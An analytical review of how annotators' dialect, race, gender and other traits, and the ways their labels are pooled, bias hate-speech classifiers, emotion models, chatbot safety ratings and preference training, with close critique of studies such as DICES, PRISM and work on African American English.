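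It is harder to say whether the new labels are better. The argument in favour is that annotators in the control group lacked knowledge that the tweet's intended readers had. "I saw his ass yesterday" isn't an insult, and an annotator who thinks it is has misunderstood the English. The dialect estimate came from the tweet's own words, so a fluent speaker wouldn't have needed it. On this view, priming gives outsiders a little of what insiders already know.

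But the instructions also told workers that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them. In the race condition, the worked examples attributed to Black authors included harmless tweets with "ass" and a reclaimed slur, both already marked as not toxic. Workers may have followed these hints without understanding the tweets any better. Sap and colleagues also mention that some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

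The experiment can't show whether priming made the labels more accurate, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose that 20 of 100 tweets in African American English are offensive by the standards of people who speak it. An unprimed panel flags 42 tweets, of which 18 are offensive and 24 harmless. A primed panel flags only 30. The 12 tweets it dropped may all be harmless, which would be an improvement. But if six of them are offensive, the panel now misses 40% of the offensive tweets, up from 10%. Missed insults in African American English are most likely to harm other Black users, such as Black women whom a Black man is harassing.

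Deciding between these possibilities would require fluent speakers of African American English to independently judge each tweet, and the experiment had no such judgements. Priming corrected a bias only to the extent that the tweets annotators no longer labelled offensive were harmless, and nobody measured that. It almost certainly helped with tweets like "I saw his ass yesterday", but as a general instruction to go easier on one group, it could replace one label bias with another. Telling annotators an author's inferred race is also worse than telling them the dialect, because the inference may be wrong and it encourages them to judge the person.

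### Annotators' beliefs and gender

There is only weak evidence that hiring Black annotators would, by itself, change how African American English is labelled. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate the same 15 posts: five in African American English, five with racist content about Black people and five with swearing. Black and White participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African American English (the estimated difference was 0.14 standard deviations). Only about 83 participants were Black, so the study can't rule out a modest effect of race, up to roughly 0.37 standard deviations.

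Participants also completed a standard scale of racist attitudes. Those who scored higher were much less likely to call the anti-Black posts racist (a correlation of −0.57) and slightly more likely to call the posts in African American English racist (0.09). Their scores did not significantly predict whether they found those posts offensive. The scores account for about a third of the variation in racism ratings for the anti-Black posts, but less than 1% for the posts in African American English. Summaries that mention both correlations in one sentence make them sound equally strong.

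In a larger set of 571 posts, rated by 173 people, posts in African American English could also contain swearing. This time conservative participants rated them as more offensive and more racist, and people with traditional values rated them as more offensive. The difference was especially large for posts containing a reclaimed slur. In the smaller set, people with traditional values had also been more offended by swearing outside the dialect. Much of the apparent reaction to African American English may therefore be a reaction to swearing, which its speakers sometimes use in friendly ways.

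The effect of annotators' gender depends on the material. Women in the 641-person study rated the anti-Black posts about a third of a standard deviation higher than men did, for both offensiveness and racism. The researchers reported no significant gender difference for posts in African American English. But on the larger set of posts, Perspective's toxicity scores for African American English correlated more closely with women's ratings of racism than with men's, and the two correlations differed by 0.22.

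*ModelCitizens* (2025) compared annotators inside and outside the groups that a message targets. Outsiders rated content targeting women as more toxic than women did, so it would be wrong to conclude that women are simply more easily offended.

The writer's gender can matter too. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) analysed 1,001 short descriptions of emotional events, each written to describe a particular emotion. With the emotion word removed, annotators chose the wrong emotion in 27.8% of judgements of men's texts and 23.6% of judgements of women's. Majority voting lowered the error rates to 23.4% and 18.2% but slightly widened the gap. Men may have written vaguer descriptions, so the gap does not prove that annotators were prejudiced, but it would still make the labels less accurate for men.

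### Anger in tweets from Los Angeles

In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested emotion models on African American English. They began with 2.7 million tweets posted in Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014. A program scored each tweet for features of the dialect, such as habitual "be", "ain't", a missing "is", regional slang and two features involving profanity. The researchers selected 875 tweets, about half with high scores and half with low ones. Twelve annotators then marked seven emotions in each tweet as absent, slight or strong. Three annotators, whom the researchers called the ingroup, were Black speakers of the dialect. The other nine did not speak it.

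The researchers treated only the ingroup annotators' answers as correct for the 406 high-scoring tweets, but used all annotators' answers for the low-scoring ones. They then compared these labels with the models' predictions.

SpanEmo, a model that social scientists often use, wrongly found anger in 60% of the anger-free tweets high in African American English, compared with 25% of those low in it. The chatbot model GPT-4o-mini made this error 2.8 times as often in tweets high in the dialect, and a model trained on GoEmotions made it 2.3 times as often. GPT-4o-mini also missed joy four times as often in tweets high in the dialect, although it rarely missed joy in either group of tweets.

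The 60% figure depends partly on the cut-off used. SpanEmo gives each emotion a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted an emotion as present if it scored at least 0.05. This very low cut-off makes false alarms common for everybody. A higher one would reduce both rates, but the gap between them might grow or shrink. The cut-off cannot explain the disparity in GPT-4o-mini's results, because that model just listed the emotions it found.

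A more basic problem is that different people set the correct labels for the two kinds of tweet. One or two ingroup annotators labelled each high-scoring tweet, while an average of 3.4 people labelled each of the others. This could have raised or lowered the apparent number of false positives among high-scoring tweets. Labels from one person are noisier, and each time that person overlooks real anger, a correct prediction is counted as a false positive. But ingroup annotators marked more anger than outsiders in both kinds of tweet, so the models might have appeared to make even more false positives if outsiders had helped to label the high-scoring tweets. Having the same people label everything would have given a cleaner comparison.

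Three people can't represent a dialect with millions of speakers, so Dorn and colleagues call their labels "silver" rather than gold. Four of the twelve annotators also co-wrote the study and so knew its purpose. However, the ingroup annotators agreed well on anger, with a kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.50 among the outgroup annotators. The tweets are more than a decade old, and slang changes quickly, so the exact rates may not hold for tweets written today.

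### Whether annotators caused the excess anger

Outsiders in this study marked less anger than ingroup annotators did, which suggests that the models were not simply copying outsiders who saw too much anger in the dialect. The only emotion outsiders over-reported in high-scoring tweets was disgust. But their labels depended more on particular words: the reclaimed slur had a stronger average effect on their emotion labels (0.29) than on ingroup annotators' (0.17). The best four models also agreed with outsiders more than with the ingroup on anger, disgust and joy. Training on outsiders' labels may therefore lead a model to label the wrong tweets as angry, even if outsiders don't report more anger in total.

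The model trained on GoEmotions showed no more disparity than SpanEmo and less than GPT-4o-mini, which worked from written instructions and a few examples. It is therefore hard to attribute the disparity to the raters in India specifically. Chatbots may also have picked up the association from their training text, in which writers may use African American English to signal aggression or rarely use it at all. Label bias is probably one of several causes, and the study did not retrain a model on ingroup labels to measure how much the disparity would shrink.

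Profanity may explain part of this result, because the researchers did not compare high-scoring tweets with equally profane tweets in other dialects. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, avoided this problem by writing the same messages in two dialects, changing mainly grammar and spelling. All 19 AI models tested were more likely to label the African American English versions as angry, by 15 percentage points on average, and 18 were more likely to label them as toxic. Profanity therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and the bias persists in models from 2025.

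Dorn and colleagues also compared GPT-4o-mini with Latimer, a version that its developer had trained further on folk tales, oral histories and grassroots publications. The ratio of false positives for anger fell only from 2.8 to 2.6, and the ratio for missed joy from 4.0 to 3.5. Latimer was slightly less accurate overall. Training on more varied text may help, but here it left most of the disparity in place.

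### Neighbourhoods that look angry

The researchers then matched the full set of tweets to neighbourhoods. The models predicted more anger where more Black people lived, with a median correlation of 0.27, and slightly less joy (−0.10). They predicted less anger (−0.51) and more joy (0.27) as the proportion of White residents rose.

These correlations are weaker evidence of bias than the false positive rates. Nobody labelled the 2.7 million tweets by hand, so some neighbourhoods may really have produced angrier ones, for example because of worse housing or policing. The predictions also correlated more strongly with the proportion of White residents than with the proportion of Black residents. Los Angeles has large Latino and Asian populations, so African American English is unlikely to account for the whole pattern. Someone who used SpanEmo to map public mood would see more anger in Black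 neighbourhoods and have no way of telling how much of it came from the model.

### Documented and possible harms

In tests, researchers have found that classifiers flag harmless tweets in African American English more often, and that emotion models label some of them angry when fluent speakers do not. The link between these results and actual harm is mostly inferred. A platform that automatically deleted everything its classifier flagged would delete far more harmless posts by speakers of the dialect. Sap and colleagues warn about this, but they did not follow any tweet from a skewed label to its removal. Many platforms also have people review flagged posts, and these reviewers may correct the mistake or repeat it.

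The same tools may leave Black users less protected from abuse. Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs (a correlation of 0.29) than with those of annotators who scored low (0.17). The researchers describe this as a pilot result, and it narrowly missed statistical significance.

A more immediate possibility is that poor labels distort research. Dorn and colleagues searched four conferences for papers from 2023 and 2024 with "emotion" in the title, and three of the 21 they found used SpanEmo. They did not check whether better labels would change those papers' conclusions.

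Harm to users of mental-health chatbots is the most serious possibility and the least documented. Dorn and colleagues and Li and colleagues both name therapeutic chatbots as a use of emotion recognition in which mistakes matter. A chatbot that mistook a joke for rage might try to calm someone who was in a good mood, or alert a counsellor unnecessarily. It might also respond to real distress as if it were hostility. These are reasonable predictions from the error rates, but neither study tested a therapeutic chatbot or observed one misjudging a patient.

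## Who decides whether a chatbot's reply is safe

Companies also ask people to judge a chatbot's own replies, and use the answers as labels to train or test it. Most such projects use three to five annotators per conversation. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), a team mostly from Google, used far more for *DICES Dataset* to see how much the verdict depends on who gives it.

The conversations come from a collection of 8,000 in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. For the first part of the dataset, 173 annotators in the United States and India rated 990 conversations. Each annotator rated only some of them, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings. For the second part, 123 Americans each rated all of another 350 conversations. The researchers aimed for equal numbers in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four racial or ethnic categories.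 After quality checks, 104 people remained: 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Their ages were less balanced, with 49 from Generation Z, 28 millennials and 27 older people.

Annotators first said whether the conversation was comprehensible, then answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply. Eight concerned serious and immediate harm, four concerned hatred or unfair bias, one concerned misinformation, and one concerned political controversy. The remaining two covered company policy, such as a ban on promoting brands or celebrities. *GRASP* (2023), a later analysis of disagreement between groups, counts 582,400 answers for the 350 conversations.

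If an annotator answered "yes" to any question, their overall verdict was "unsafe". By this rule, just over 60% of verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". An objection to a celebrity endorsement counted as much as an objection to incitement. The rule also magnifies careless errors, since someone who wrongly clicked "yes" on 2% of questions would end up with "unsafe" verdicts on about 28% of harmless conversations.

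### Experts and the crowd

Google's trust-and-safety experts labelled the same 350 conversations. One expert chose each label and a pool of five verified it. Their labels differed from the crowd's majority vote in 34% of conversations. In 30% only the experts said "unsafe", and in 4% only the crowd did. The researchers had picked the conversations so that about half would be labelled unsafe. If the experts considered half of them unsafe, the crowd's majority missed roughly three in five of those.

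Whether the crowd was wrong depends on what the label is for. The experts write the guidelines, so they should know better than a newcomer whether a reply breaks a rule about endorsements. They have less authority to judge whether a reply would stir up hatred against a group they may not belong to.

Part of the gap comes from majority voting, which hides the objections of even a large minority. A company could instead flag any reply that at least 30% of annotators object to. This would catch more of the replies the experts flagged, but also more that the experts considered harmless.

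### Three or five annotators in place of a hundred

In one of the 350 conversations in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully said it would be there when the user returned. Of the 104 annotators, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among Black annotators, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White annotators.

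An ordinary project would have asked five people to rate the reply. Five annotators drawn at random from this pool would produce an "unsafe" majority about two-thirds of the time, so the reply would pass in about one project in three. Five White annotators would produce that majority about 25% of the time, and five Black annotators about 83%. Even though this pool was deliberately diverse, 28% of random five-person panels would have no Black member, as would 47% of three-person panels.

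Small panels also measure disagreement badly. If a third of the pool of raters objects to a reply, the share who object in a panel of five will typically be off by about 21 percentage points, compared with less than 5 in a panel of 104. A developer who sees one objection from a panel of five can't tell whether it came from a careless worker or represents the view of a large minority.

Large panels are expensive. The 36,400 verdicts on these 350 conversations could have covered 7,280 conversations with five people each, most of the original collection. Homan and colleagues suggest that when money is short, each annotator should rate fewer conversations so that more people can rate each one. That makes sense for studying disagreement, but less clearly for training a safety filter, which also needs examples of many kinds of harm. Aroyo and colleagues did not settle the ideal panel size. They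 also trained no model on the labels, so readers can only infer the effect on a finished chatbot.

### Age, race and gender

To find out which annotators were stricter, Homan and colleagues combined both parts of the dataset: 252 people, 1,340 conversations and about 101,000 verdicts. Comparing group averages could mislead, since some people are strict about everything and some conversations are worse than others. The researchers therefore used a multilevel model, which gives every annotator and every conversation a baseline of its own:

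strictness of a verdict = annotator's baseline + conversation's baseline + demographic effects + chance.

The table gives odds ratios for a stricter verdict, with 95% intervals in brackets. White annotators are the comparison group for race. The first column comes from a model in which each characteristic has the same effect for everyone. The second comes from a model that allows the effect of race to vary with gender, age, education and the round of data collection.

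| | One effect for everybody | Effects vary in combination |
|---|---|---|
| Older age (trend) | 0.67 (0.61–0.74) | 0.65 (0.55–0.77) |
| Women compared with men | 1.25 (0.98–1.59) | 1.27 (0.85–1.88) |
| Black | 1.14 (0.78–1.70) | 0.83 (0.46–1.48) |
| Latino | 1.28 (0.89–1.86) | 0.81 (0.45–1.44) |
| East Asian | 0.53 (0.36–0.77) | 0.87 (0.36–2.07) |
| South Asian | 3.08 (2.17–4.39) | 1.27 (0.82–2.00) |
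| Indigenous | 2.27 (1.24–4.23) | 1.18 (0.48–2.98) |
| Extra factor for East Asian women | – | 0.47 (0.23–0.93) |
| Extra factor for South Asian women | – | 1.56 (0.87–2.83) |

If someone flags one conversation in five, their odds of flagging are 1 to 4. An odds ratio of 0.67 lowers those odds to 1 to 6, or one conversation in seven. According to the model, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio lies inside the interval, and an interval that includes 1 is compatible with no difference. The ratios show the direction of a difference more reliably than its size, because they come from a probit model, whose coefficients don't convert exactly into odds ratios. True odds ratios would be further from 1.

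Age has a clear effect in both columns, with younger annotators flagging more replies as unsafe. The paper's table, graph and discussion all show this trend, although one sentence mistakenly reverses it. The trend is only an average, and the oldest group was more likely than Generation Z to call the lynching reply unsafe (67% against 55%).

Homan and colleagues conclude that race has no clear effect by itself and matters only in combination with other factors, such as gender or the severity of the conversation, but their table doesn't really support the first claim. The plain racial comparisons in the second column apply only to the model's baseline group, which is college-educated men in the first round of data collection. In the first column, which covers all annotators, South Asian annotators were clearly stricter than White ones and East Asian annotators were clearly more lenient. The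 differences for Black and Latino annotators are too uncertain to support a conclusion.

The South Asian result may not be due to ethnicity. More than half of the people who annotated the 990 conversations worked in India, and the model did not include country as a variable. National culture, familiarity with American topics and local working practices could all have contributed.

The evidence for combinations of race and gender is mixed. Among White annotators, women were somewhat stricter than men (a ratio of 1.27). Among East Asian annotators, women were more lenient than men (a ratio of 0.59, after multiplying by the extra factor for East Asian women). Among South Asian annotators, the ratio is about 2, but the interval for the extra factor includes 1, so the gender gap may not differ from that among White annotators.

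Severity mattered most for Indigenous annotators. Their estimated chance of saying "unsafe" rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones, while White annotators' chance rose by only 11 percentage points. But only ten annotators were Indigenous, and they came from several peoples. The paper also highlights an odds ratio of 3.1 for Indigenous annotators without a college education, but the interval runs from 0.8 to 15.7, which is compatible with anything from slightly lower odds to odds more than fifteen times as high.

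### Removing "unreliable" annotators

Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 of 123 annotators, or 15%, for poor work. Warning signs included giving every conversation the same label and often finishing in less than half the median time of two minutes. Homan and colleagues, several of whom worked on both papers, also list disagreeing unusually often with other annotators. The researchers inspected the suspicious answers by hand before excluding anyone.

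Such a filter can remove a minority's view along with careless work, which is especially risky in a dataset meant to record disagreement. A manual check reduces this risk only if the person doing it can recognise what the dissenters noticed, such as a coded insult.

The filter removed 14 of 61 men but only 5 of 62 women. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 40, though men may have worked less carefully. It removed 6 of 29 Black annotators, 5 of 30 White ones and none of the 22 Latino ones. These numbers are too small to show racial bias, and the Black and White rates (21% and 17%) are close. They also can't show whether any of the 19 people removed sincerely disagreed with the other annotators. Showing people the same conversation twice would be a fairer test, since a careless annotator will often contradict an earlier answer, while someone who sincerely disagrees usually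 won't.

### AI models as annotators

AI models cost far less than human annotators, so developers increasingly use them to label data. In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Okpala and Cheng (2025) had models including GPT-4 and Llama 3 label seven hate-speech datasets, then trained classifiers on the labels. Replacing human annotators did not remove the bias, as the classifiers had a higher false positive rate for tweets in African American English than for tweets in standard American English.

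In an experiment by Sap and colleagues, people labelled fewer tweets offensive when they were told the tweets' dialect. When Okpala and Cheng gave AI models the same information, the models labelled a larger share of tweets in African American English hateful or abusive. This may be because people use the hint to reconsider what a word means, while models associate the dialect's name with hostile text, but that is a guess.

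Testing how a model responds to people's names or stated ethnicity may not reveal bias against their dialect. *Who Speaks Matters* (2025) found that dialect features in a message changed models' hate-speech labels more often than explicitly stating the speaker's identity did, although larger models were more stable. When Törnberg had 19 models judge whether people were hireable, names associated with Black Americans raised the share of "yes" answers by 3 percentage points on average, while writing the same introduction in African American English lowered it by 31 points.

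Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, asked which people models resemble least. They had four small Llama and Qwen models rate messages from four datasets, one of which had annotators from many world regions. For every human label y, they calculated a mismatch score,

(1/K) × [(1 − p_y)² + Σ p_j²],

where K is the number of possible labels, p_y is the probability the model gave to the human's label, and the sum runs over all the other labels. Three quartiles of these scores summarised each annotator. The "ghost annotator" is a similar summary of the model, based only on messages where it chose a label that no human had chosen. The researchers then ranked the annotators by their similarity to the ghost.

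If region, age and gender made no difference, about 25% of each group would fall in the most similar quarter. When the researchers built the ghost from any of the other three datasets, 21–22% of men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa fell in that quarter, the lowest share of the ten groups examined. The highest share, 28–29%, was among women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. The young African men were the largest group, with 169 people. Lai and colleagues conclude that adding annotators from a group isn't enough to make models match its judgements, and suspect that the models' original training text is the cause.

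That conclusion goes too far. The researchers did not train the models on these annotators' labels, so the size of the group could not have influenced the models. The gap is also small. About 36 of the 169 men were in the most similar quarter, where 42 would be expected, and chance could easily produce that shortfall. The percentages were nearly identical for all four models and all three datasets, which could reflect either a shared bias or a method that ranks people in much the same order whatever the model does. When the ghost came from the annotators' own dataset, the young African men were the worst matched for only two of the four models.

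### Asking a model to answer as a group

Another idea is to ask the model to judge a comment as a particular kind of person would, such as a Black woman. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this with 23 openly available models on five-point ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. They compared whole distributions of answers, because averages can hide disagreement. In one example, four men and four women gave a comment the same average rating for offensiveness. The men all chose the second or third point, while two women called the comment completely inoffensive and one called it very offensive.

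Their similarity score is

s = 1 − (1/4) × Σ |P_k − Q_k|,

where P_k and Q_k are the shares of the model's and the group's answers at or below point k, and k runs from 1 to 4. Identical distributions score 1, and distributions at opposite ends of the scale score 0. The men and women in the example score 0.75 against each other.

Without demographic instructions, the models were generally closest to White and college-educated annotators. Among models trained to follow instructions, the average score was 0.047 higher for White annotators than for Black annotators. Scores for men and women were almost the same.

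Telling those models to answer as a Black person lowered their similarity to Black annotators by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 for offensiveness. The 0.074 drop is equivalent to moving 30% of the model's answers one step further from the group's. For Black women, similarity on offensiveness fell by 0.087. White and male profiles slightly increased the models' similarity to the matching annotators.

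The models seem to have exaggerated or invented group differences. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than annotators in general, but giving the models a Black profile raised their ratings by 0.080. Women differed from the overall average by only 0.003, yet a female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, likewise found that models given demographic personas had biases that differed significantly from those of human annotators.

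The problem may lie in the later stages of training, because a demographic profile improved the match for nearly all the base versions, which had only learned to predict text. The human figures are rough. Each text had only about six ratings, so a group's "distribution" for one text was often a single person's answer. Occhipinti and colleagues repeated their comparisons in ways that allowed for this and reached the same main conclusions. They did not test the leading commercial models, which may behave differently.

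### How much demographics predict

The results for human annotators in that study also suggest that demographics predict ratings only weakly. The largest difference between groups was 0.052, about a fifth of one step on the five-point scale. Occhipinti and colleagues also cite two 2025 studies, by Orlikowski and colleagues and by Sorensen and colleagues, which found that a person's earlier ratings or stated values predict their ratings better than demographic labels do.

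In the chatbot data, too, people within a group differ widely. After allowing for demographics, an annotator one standard deviation stricter than average had 2.25 times the average odds of giving a stricter verdict, and the odds for two random people with the same demographic profile would typically differ by a factor of about 2.5. In the table above, only the gap between South Asian and White annotators is larger. In a model without demographics, the figure for one standard deviation was 2.33, so race, gender, age and education explained little of why some annotators were stricter. The two models probably covered slightly different people, because 44 had not reported their race. By another measure in the same analysis, demographics and the round of data collection together accounted for about 30% of the variation in verdicts, so it remains uncertain how much demographics explain.

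Raters' experiences may affect their judgments more than their demographic categories do. Homan and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Kumar and colleagues in which 17,280 people rated social media posts. LGBTQ+ participants were more likely to call posts toxic, while people who often saw others being targeted were less likely to. A form that asks only for race, age and gender would record neither characteristic.

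The strongest counterargument is that averaging over hundreds of conversations obscures the few in which group membership matters. Most conversations have nothing to do with lynching, and there is no reason to expect Black and White annotators to differ about medical misinformation. About 22% of the 350 conversations concerned race, so a real difference confined to some of those would barely affect the overall ratio.

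The lynching example can't prove this point, because the researchers chose it as an illustration and a gap that large could appear by chance in several of 350 conversations. A fair test would choose conversations about a particular group in advance, then compare members' ratings with everyone else's. It would need dozens of annotators from that group. One Black annotator on a panel of five can't represent Black annotators' views, since 30% of Black annotators did not rate even the lynching reply unsafe.

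## Whose preferences chatbots are trained on

Chatbots learn what to avoid from safety verdicts, while preference data influence almost everything else about their replies, from length to moral assumptions. Companies rarely disclose whose preferences they used.

### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI described the annotators it used for InstructGPT (2022), the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) reports that these annotators were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. Most developers who have since published human-written preference data have left out such details.

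The number of annotators can be small. Anthropic's public dataset from 2022 contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 people, an average of nearly 1,500 each, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) report in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The dataset doesn't record which annotator made which choice, so nobody can check whether some had unusual tastes.

As of 2026, chatbot developers still disclose little about how they use annotators. Xu and colleagues found that the major developers had virtually stopped describing their annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) surveyed landmark papers on RLHF and found that developers often explain only partly, or not at all, why they chose, instructed and checked annotators as they did. Outside researchers therefore study openly available models and collect their own preference data, which may not resemble the data used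 to train the leading commercial chatbots.

### How pooled choices drown out a minority

The Bradley-Terry model, 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), links a reward model's scores to annotators' choices. The scores depend on the prompt and the reply but not on the annotator, so one set of scores has to fit everyone's choices.

Suppose that 85 of every 100 annotators mildly prefer reply A and choose it 65% of the time. The other 15 strongly prefer B and choose it 99% of the time. The pooled share for A is

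0.85 × 0.65 + 0.15 × 0.01 = 0.554,

so the reward model scores A about 0.22 higher than B. If the developer fitted a separate model to each group, the majority's scores would favour A by 0.62 and the minority's would favour B by 4.60. The average of those two gaps, weighted by group size, favours B by 0.16. Pooling the choices has reversed the result.

The minority's strength of feeling has little effect on the pooled reward because each choice counts once, however much the annotator cares. If the minority chose B only 90% of the time, their own gap would be less than half as large (2.20), but A's pooled lead would rise only from 0.22 to 0.27. This comparison assumes that a point of reward means the same thing to everyone, but a person who always picks B might just be more consistent than other people.

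Training then magnifies the pooled result. In the standard formulation, it multiplies the chatbot's original probability of giving each reply by e^(r/β) and rescales the results, where β controls how far the chatbot can move from its original behaviour. If annotators split 55 to 45 in favour of A over B, the two replies were equally likely at first, and β is 0.1, the trained chatbot will give A rather than B about 90% of the time.

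A bias that most annotators share is magnified in the same way. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) demonstrated this with simulated annotators. The researchers signed the replies in a public dataset with first names that suggested a woman or a man, and a Black or a White person. They gave sixty simulated annotators biases averaging about 1 point of reward, enough to choose the favoured kind of name 73% of the time when two replies were equally good. They then trained a chatbot on the recorded choices using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that needs no separate reward model. The chatbot used an even mix of names before this training, and the favoured kind with a probability of 0.96 afterwards.

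Adding a number for each annotator's bias towards the names removed 81–95% of this shift. But the method only corrects a bias that the developer has identified in advance.

### Dialects, languages and countries' opinions

Ryan and colleagues looked for cultural skew in four chat models built on the openly available base models Llama 2 and Mistral. Developers usually train a base model on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and then on preferences.

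The dialect test used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and another guesses a secret word. The players spoke American, Nigerian or Indian English, and the model had to guess the word from the transcript. The base models were right about 5–8% of the time, with a gap of about 1 percentage point between dialects. After training, the models did better in all three dialects, but the gap grew to as much as 17.1 points.

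Most of the gap appeared during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training. In one Mistral-based model, supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 36.3 points for American English, 27.9 for Nigerian English and 20.3 for Indian English. Preference training changed accuracy much less, although one model made a further significant gain in American English only.

The small gap at the start is weak evidence that the base models understood the dialects equally well, because a model that nearly always fails has little room to do worse in one dialect than in another. The base models may already have understood American English better, and fine-tuning may have exposed the difference by teaching them how to play the game.

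For other languages, the training helped more often than it hurt. On a reading-comprehension test in nine languages, most scores rose significantly and none fell significantly. Results were mixed on a second test, which asked models to find an answer in a passage. A model fine-tuned on conversations that were 99.9% English got significantly worse in six of the nine languages. Another model improved in six, probably because 13.1% of its supposedly English training examples were in other languages. All four chat models got worse in Bengali, which had just 71 examples in the second of these training sets.

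The researchers compared the models' answers to 245 opinion survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Llama 2's answers were 2.5 percentage points closer to Nigerians' than to Americans' before further training, and 3.5 points closer to Americans' afterwards. The models' answers also moved towards American opinion relative to opinion in China and Jordan, but not significantly relative to opinion in Germany or Australia.

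### Annotators or web text

These results are weak evidence about human annotators, because only one of the four chat models, Llama 2 Chat, was trained on human preferences. The other three were trained on preference labels from GPT-4. GPT-4 was itself trained partly on human feedback, so some annotators' preferences may have influenced these models indirectly. Meta never released the version of Llama 2 Chat from before preference training, so outsiders can't separate the effect of its annotators' preferences from that of its example conversations.

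One of Ryan and colleagues' experiments suggests that the base model matters more than preference training on some subjects. They used the reward model from the training of a chatbot called Starling to score 181 countries as answers to 554 Reddit questions, such as which country has the best flag. For the countries that Gallup had asked Americans about in 2017, the reward model's ranking was very close to the Americans' (a rank correlation of 0.93). Yet Starling's own ranking stayed close to that of its Mistral base model. Preference training evidently has little effect on subjects it doesn't cover, so a skewed opinion in a finished chatbot may come from the web text that the base model was trained on.

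Training the same model on different groups' labels directly tests the annotators' influence. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they most likely describe odds rather than points on the five-point scale.

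The researchers then trained seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Training on women's ratings gave slightly less toxic replies than training on men's, by 0.035 on the researchers' measure. Replies were more emotionally aware after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives' (by 0.049), and on White participants' ratings than on Black participants' (by 0.046). Who labels the data can change how a model behaves, though the differences in this experiment were only a few percentage points.

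Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the chatbots' emotional awareness, and its scoring may be closer to the standards of White or liberal Americans. The scores therefore don't establish that White annotators make chatbots more emotionally aware. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but that doesn't show whose standards the experts were using. Black participants had also rated the original replies more generously, which may have left less contrast between good and bad replies for a model to learn from.

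How the researchers combined the ratings affected toxicity more than the annotators' gender did. Each reply had about three ratings, and annotators disagreed in 85% of cases.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First annotator's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

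Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. Keeping every rating may have worked better partly because it provided about three times as many training examples. But averaging the ratings did nearly as well. Averaging and using only the first annotator's rating both leave one label per reply, so the difference between their results is better evidence that discarding opinions worsens results. A five-point scale also reduced toxicity more than a yes-or-no scale (−0.242 against −0.198), although the yes-or-no version had less data because it left out neutral ratings.

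### PRISM and wider recruitment

The most obvious fix is to ask a wider range of people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples designed to match the census in Britain and the United States. Most then had about six conversations with chatbots, two of which were meant to be about their values and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it.

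The ranking of the 21 models depended on who rated them. One Mistral model rose seven places among participants from Africa, and a small Llama model fell seven places among those from Asia. Some of these shifts are probably due to chance. Rankings based on random groups of 100 people were so noisy that the top ten models were almost tied, and the regional comparison divided 1,246 people among seven regions. People also chose their own topics, so a model could lose places in one region because participants there asked about something it handled badly.

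In a second analysis, the researchers examined who gains and who loses when one group chooses the chatbot for everyone. They repeatedly drew groups of people from the American sample and calculated how satisfied different parts of the population would be if everyone used the model that the group rated highest. Groups of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the whole population less well than those chosen by 100 representative people. Groups of 100 White people chose models that suited the population slightly better on average but left non-White people worse off.

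Even the most popular model was the favourite only 45% of the time when it was among the four options. However, the experiment involved choosing between finished models. Training a new model on each group's ratings might have produced larger or smaller differences.

PRISM participants were still disproportionately White, Western and educated. All of them spoke English and did paid tasks online, so the project included people from many countries but only a narrow group within most of them.

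### Replies that are too much alike

Recruiting a wider range of annotators achieves little if the replies they choose between are all alike, as when all of them use American spelling. Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Meta, give the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith and others would want a secular one, but annotators may be shown only secular replies.

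The team surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples chosen to represent each country. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. Each prompt came with four replies: an ordinary one from a Llama model, two that expressed opposite values, and a balanced one. The main contrasts were between traditional and secular values, and between "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, and values of self-expression.

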